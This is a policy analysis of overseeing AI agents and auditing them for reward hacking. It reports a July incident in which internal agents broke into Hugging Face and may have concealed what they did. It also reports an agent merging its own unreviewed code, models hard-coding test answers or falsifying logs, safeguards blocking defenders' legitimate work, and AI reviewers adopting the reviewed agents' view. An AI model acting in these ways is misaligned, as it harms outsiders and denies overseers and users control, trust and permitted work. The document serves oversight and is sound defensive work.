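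| Scope | "The agent can reach only the systems on the attached list. The network blocks everything else. [Name] tests the block before each job." | Partner |
| Hidden regression tests | "Keep 20 variants of the original fault where the agent cannot read them. Accept a patch only if it passes them all and the software still does its normal work." | Partner |
| Permission to stop | "'No flaw found' and 'no safe repair found' are acceptable results. Report what you tried, then stop." | Developer supplies the instruction; partner reviews the reports |
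| Credentials | "Give the agent its own account with the least access the job requires. The account expires when the job ends. It cannot approve the agent's changes or alter logs." | Partner |
| Live monitoring | "Disconnect the agent automatically if it tries to reach a blocked system or change a log. A named person watches for other alerts while it runs." | Whoever runs the agent |
| Emergency contact | "Someone with authority to stop the agent answers [number] at any hour, including calls from outsiders." | Both |

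The partner should enforce the scope through network controls because the agent's instructions can be wrong, as Anthropic's were about internet access, or the agent can ignore them. The controls also have to cover shared services such as the one OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet. Tested limits would also help a company show that its agent strayed by accident. The executive order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal computer-crime law generally requires intent, so a company is an unlikely target if its agent strayed by accident.

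Hidden regression tests check whether a repair fixed the whole flaw or only the reported example. If a patch failed on 10% of the possible variants of that example, testing 20 randomly chosen variants would expose the failure about 88% of the time. If it failed on only 1%, the same test would expose the failure about 18% of the time, so a person should still read any patch to an important system. The partner should replace variants after the agent has seen them.

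Permission to stop without finding a flaw works only if the partner is willing to accept that result. Judging an agent by the number of flaws it finds gives it a reason to exaggerate, even if its instructions allow it to stop. The agent may also give up too easily. The partner can check for this by adding a few known flaws to a copy of the software and seeing whether the agent finds them.

The credentials rule covers the passwords and accounts that the agent uses inside the partner's systems. Anthropic's programme already limits how long customers can use the same key to reach Claude, but a short-lived key for Claude does not help if the agent holds a permanent administrator password. The ban on an agent approving its own changes would have stopped the agent in Transluce's records from merging its own unreviewed code.

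Monitoring has to be live because harm can spread quickly. The malicious package in one of Anthropic's incidents reached real systems within about an hour, so someone reading the logs the next morning would have been too late. Only a few unmistakable acts should trigger the automatic disconnection, or false alarms will interrupt so much work that staff turn it off.

The emergency number should be easy for outsiders to find. Hugging Face detected and stopped its attacker without knowing that the attacker belonged to OpenAI, so it did not know whom to call. Covino and colleagues suggest giving agents that deal with critical infrastructure a persistent, verifiable identifier. The network should attach the identifier, because an agent trying to hide could remove one it controlled.

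### When restrictions hinder defenders

Security teams, by contrast, complain that developers already restrict these models too much. Covino and colleagues report that Hugging Face said safeguards on the leading commercial models hindered its defence during the July attack. Defenders often need to analyse malicious code or confirm that a flaw is real, and a filter may be unable to tell these requests from an attacker's.

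When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, its head of product management for research acknowledged to Axios that some legitimate security work might go to a different model (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Claude may block permitted work even for approved users of the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the program's basic tier within two days and for the next tier within two weeks, although next-tier decisions were taking longer. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, so a defender that applied when it first noticed a similar attack might get basic access only as the attack ended. Organisations should therefore apply before they need access.

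Partners can also lose approved access. On June 12, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes how this frustrated security customers. A partner should keep a second model ready and test it under the same guidance, since a team in an emergency will have no time to learn how a new model fails.

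The draft guidance should not make this problem worse, because it limits what the agent can access, not what a defender can ask it to do. A team can have an agent analyse malicious code on an isolated computer without risk to outsiders. Good isolation may justify looser filters, because a developer can more safely allow dangerous work if the results stay contained. Isolation cannot fully replace filters, though, since a dishonest employee could still carry the results out.

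The guidance conflicts with defenders' needs when an agent must act on live systems during an attack, for example by closing accounts or blocking traffic, because a scope list written for routine repairs would be too narrow. The partner should prepare a wider emergency scope in advance, still limited to its own systems. A named person can then switch it on for perhaps 12 hours, with the same logging. Without an emergency scope, staff under pressure may remove the limits altogether.

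Small organisations have the hardest time, since a rural hospital may have nobody who can build an isolated network or watch an agent overnight. The executive order directs agencies to help such hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but provides no new money. In August, Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers and for improving critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits don't cover the staff needed to supervise the model. The developer or a security contractor should supply small organisations with a ready-made environment that includes the network limits, expiring accounts and monitoring.

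## Checking the results and deciding what follows from them

Suppose a developer reports that its new model hacked in 12 of 600 tasks (2%). An outside evaluator then runs 300 fresh tasks of the same kind and finds 15 hacks (5%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large only once or twice in a hundred such comparisons, so a regulator would have good reason to ask questions. But the evaluator cannot tell from a rerun whether the developer left out a batch of worse results, so somebody also has to see the developer's own records.

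### Four ways to check a figure

| Who checks | Access | Cost | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Complete | Only the tests | None | The company decides what to count |
| An outside evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to | About $400,000 of computing for METR's six days at OpenAI, plus staff time | Partial, since the company can decline to invite the evaluator back | The company can narrow the scope |
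| A government tester | Models that developers submit, plus classified information | $84 million to $100 million a year, on current proposals for CAISI | Independent of the company, but not of politicians | Too few experts, and results may stay secret |
| Evaluators inside the company | Continuous, and can include training and internal models | Year-round salaries for a team at each company | Depends on who chooses and pays them | They may come to share the company's assumptions |

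A company can provide its own statement with little effort, so it is practical to require one from every developer, and penalties for false statements make these statements more credible. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend. An independent evaluator will still produce unreliable results if the test is flawed.

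### The investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the July attack is a good guide to how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, including some the investigators already had. They didn't learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name.

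They also tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Auditors could check a reward hacking rate in much the same way. They could pick test runs at random from a record that the testing team does not control, such as the log of computer use, and ask to see each one. If the developer produced all 100 of 100 runs, the auditors could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% were missing.

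The scope was narrower than METR would have liked. On July 28, METR had published a description of what an independent investigation should ask after an incident like this. The next day it agreed seven questions with OpenAI. Six of them closely matched METR's own, covering which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they concealed what they did or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement left out three of METR's topics:

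- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to address it

A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely train its next model would need answers to all three questions, and getting them would require more access than METR had. Investigators would need transcripts from other months to find a pattern, and training records to trace the cause. They would also have to run experiments on the internal model to learn what else the agents might do. But OpenAI had deactivated the model and said its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another incident were also out of scope.

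OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR was free to state whether the redactions mattered, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text noted this. Any contract for an outside evaluation should give the evaluator that freedom, because readers otherwise cannot judge what is missing.

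METR took no payment, only the computing credits, but it faced a subtler pressure. Its investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access would remove most of this pressure, because a developer could not respond to an unwelcome report by refusing the next visit.

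The investigators also relied on AI agents using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, most of which were extremely long, often millions of tokens. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The reviewing agents also often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also used GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

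METR says it could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Future auditors will probably face the same choice, but they could have another developer's model read the same transcripts. They could also mix in transcripts with known misconduct and count how many the AI reader catches.

### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for regular checks. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the lowest, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-1 reflects the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements,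 and examines the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

An AAL-1 audit could confirm the reward hacking rate for one version of a model. Confirming that the developer had reported every run and every model it uses internally would require an audit closer to AAL-2. METR's investigation falls between the two levels. The investigators read unredacted transcripts and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they studied one incident, not the company's safety practices.

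Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a developer changes the model. They recommend standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work from an audit requirement. Legislators should consider this when deciding how much auditing to require, but it is no reason to doubt the case for waiting periods.

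### Independent evaluators in Massachusetts and California

Illinois will have auditors check whether developers follow their own frameworks, and the Massachusetts Senate wants outsiders to evaluate the models as well. The amendment in *Senate No. 3224* (2026), as Senator Rush offered it on July 23, would require a large frontier developer to engage an independent evaluator at least every 120 days. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers to its questions. Within 30 days of delivering its report, the evaluator would publish a version that said whether it disagreed with the developer's risk assessment and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate.

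The amendment bars evaluators from depending financially on the developer, but lets the developer pay them at market rates if the state has not arranged other funding. Payment cannot depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator could still soften its findings in the hope of being hired again four months later. Public or pooled funding would be a better solution, and the amendment directs the attorney general to arrange it if the legislature provides money. The evaluations would cover only catastrophic risk, so the legislature would also need to add a reward hacking test on fresh tasks.

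The provision may not become law. It is part of an economic development bill that the Senate passed on July 24, but the House version has no rules on frontier AI. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators from the two chambers received the bill on July 30 and had not agreed by December 3. The bill expires if it does not reach the governor by January 5, 2027. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reports that the House majority leader did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 of its outstanding bills. Even if this one passes, the negotiators could drop the AI provisions.

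The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as at odds with other large companies over the four-monthly evaluations. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that OpenAI has warned that the state's plans would cause confusion.

California lawmakers introduced a stronger bill, AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7. It would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). According to Newsweek, the state would assign the evaluators, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. Developers would also have to assess severe risks before using a model internally, which would cover models like the one that did most of the damage in July. A companion bill, SB 27, would require monthly reports, with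 independent verification, on how developers divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers.

The state has already begun to prepare for more auditing. Laws signed in September set up a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

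An evaluator inside the company could watch a training run as it happened. At OpenAI, an evaluator might have learned in May that agents were using a message board, and could have asked why nobody had stopped them. But people who share an office with a company's staff for years can start to think like them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one nuclear power plant. California could limit evaluators to two years at a company and have them report directly to the state.

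### Testing by the government

CAISI can use classified information and does not need developers' fees. Anthropic says it already submits its systems to CAISI and UK AISI before deployment. The Institute for Progress recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and wants it to be able to advise senior officials directly. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year.

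Either budget is more than 200 times the cost of the computing that METR used at OpenAI. Khan expects the real constraints to be secure facilities and experts, who are scarce and whom the companies can pay more. Khan also questions plans to have CAISI certify private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them itself. That might be faster, and companies would not be paying their own assessors. This is a good argument for assessing each company annually, but a weaker one for continuously checking every new version.

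Government testing does little to help buyers if the tester cannot publish its results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. A statute that relies on CAISI should therefore require it to publish reward hacking rates, even if it keeps its findings on weapons and cyberattacks secret.

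### From publication to prohibition

A regulator that has confirmed a bad result should respond in proportion to it. The steps below run from the mildest to the most severe, and in an emergency the regulator should be able to go straight to the last step.

| Consequence | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Any result, good or bad | The agency publishes the confirmed rate next to the developer's own |
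| Correction plan | The confirmed rate is well above the reported one, or the model has a new and serious way of cheating | The developer explains the cause within 30 days, and an evaluator retests the model on fresh tasks |
| Limits on high-consequence uses | The model fails the retest, or it falsifies results or disables checks | The developer stops supplying the model for named uses, such as unattended security work |
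| Delay | Important evidence about a new model is missing, or an evaluator has found a serious problem that nobody can explain | The developer waits 30 days before release or wider internal use, renewable once |
| Prohibition | The model attacks outsiders or defeats oversight, and the developer cannot contain it | The developer may only study the model in isolation |

Publication should be automatic, so that officials cannot suppress a result that embarrasses a favoured company. The correction plan should identify a cause, because a developer could otherwise train the model to pass the retest without fixing the cause. A developer that knowingly publishes a false rate should also pay a penalty, whatever the model's true rate is.

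Restrictions work best when they apply to a specific use. In June, a White House order on foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety, it was the administration's first order restricting access to a company's model. The order was not about reward hacking, but it shows how a restriction can affect far more customers than it targets. Developers already vet partners in biology and cybersecurity, so they could withdraw a model from one kind of work while still offering it to other customers.

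Even a short delay can also take up much of a model's time as the latest version. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks, so a 30-day delay would have taken up over 40% of that time. A regulator should therefore delay a release only when it expects to learn something in the extra time.

### Whether a tester may block a release

OpenAI and Anthropic published competing answers to this question in June 2026. OpenAI would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. Khan accepts there is a legitimate reason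 not to let one agency decide what companies may release.

Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. Quartz (2026) reports that it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and require independent testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would limit the blocking power to biological weapons, cybersecurity, control over AI systems and automated AI research, with safeguards against political favouritism, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes fines for breaking the rules, which would be tied to a developer's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. In the framework itself, Anthropic (2026) adds that complying with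 federal rules should not protect a developer from liability under state law.

A high reward hacking rate would probably not stop a release under either proposal. Under Anthropic's plan, a model that falsified its logs might raise a concern about control, but one that hard-coded test answers would not. This seems right, because the rate measures how often a model cheats, not how much harm it does. The power to block a release is still worth having for models that attack outsiders or defeat oversight, since neither publishing the result nor suing later would undo the damage.

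Both June proposals focus on release, so blocking or delaying a deployment would not have stopped an internal model like OpenAI's. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would go further than the June proposals. It would place evaluators inside the laboratories, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. California's AB 1 would similarly let the state's emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release.

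Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Khan warns of a gap if Congress overrides state laws before CAISI has working tests. The federal bill should therefore leave state laws in force until CAISI has tested its first models.

### Why one limit does not suit every use

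The harm from a given rate of reward hacking depends on what the model can reach. A model with a rate of 0.1% will hack about 1,000 times in a million tasks. If it writes code on an isolated computer and programmers review its work, it will produce up to 1,000 pieces of bad code, many of which the reviewers will catch. If it can reach the internet, and one hack in 100 involves breaking into somebody else's system, there will be about ten break-ins.

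A buyer can work out its own limit. Let n be the number of tasks a year, m the share of hacks that the buyer's checks miss, h the average cost of each missed hack, and L the yearly loss that the buyer is willing to accept. The highest acceptable rate is then

p = L / (n × m × h).

The figures below are invented, and each buyer accepts a loss of $1 million a year. The last column gives the number of runs without a hack needed to establish the rate with 95% confidence, assuming the detector misses nothing.

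| Use | Tasks a year | Hacks missed | Cost of each | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that programmers review | 1,000,000 | 20% | $500 | 1% | 300 |
| Choosing drug candidates for laboratory tests | 10,000 | 50% | $100,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Repairing an electricity company's live controls | 1,000 | 10% | $50 million | 0.02% | 15,000 |

A single limit of 0.1% would be ten times stricter than the programmers need and five times too loose for the electricity company. The average loss is also a poor guide when people could die, so a regulator might set a stricter limit for such work or require a person to approve every change.

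The electricity company would struggle to find 15,000 different and realistic repair tasks, so it could not confirm that any model met its limit. It would do better to improve its checks by trying each repair on an isolated copy of the controls and having a second engineer review it. If this cut the share of missed hacks from 10% to 1%, the acceptable rate of hacking would rise to 0.2%, which would take 1,500 runs without a hack to confirm.
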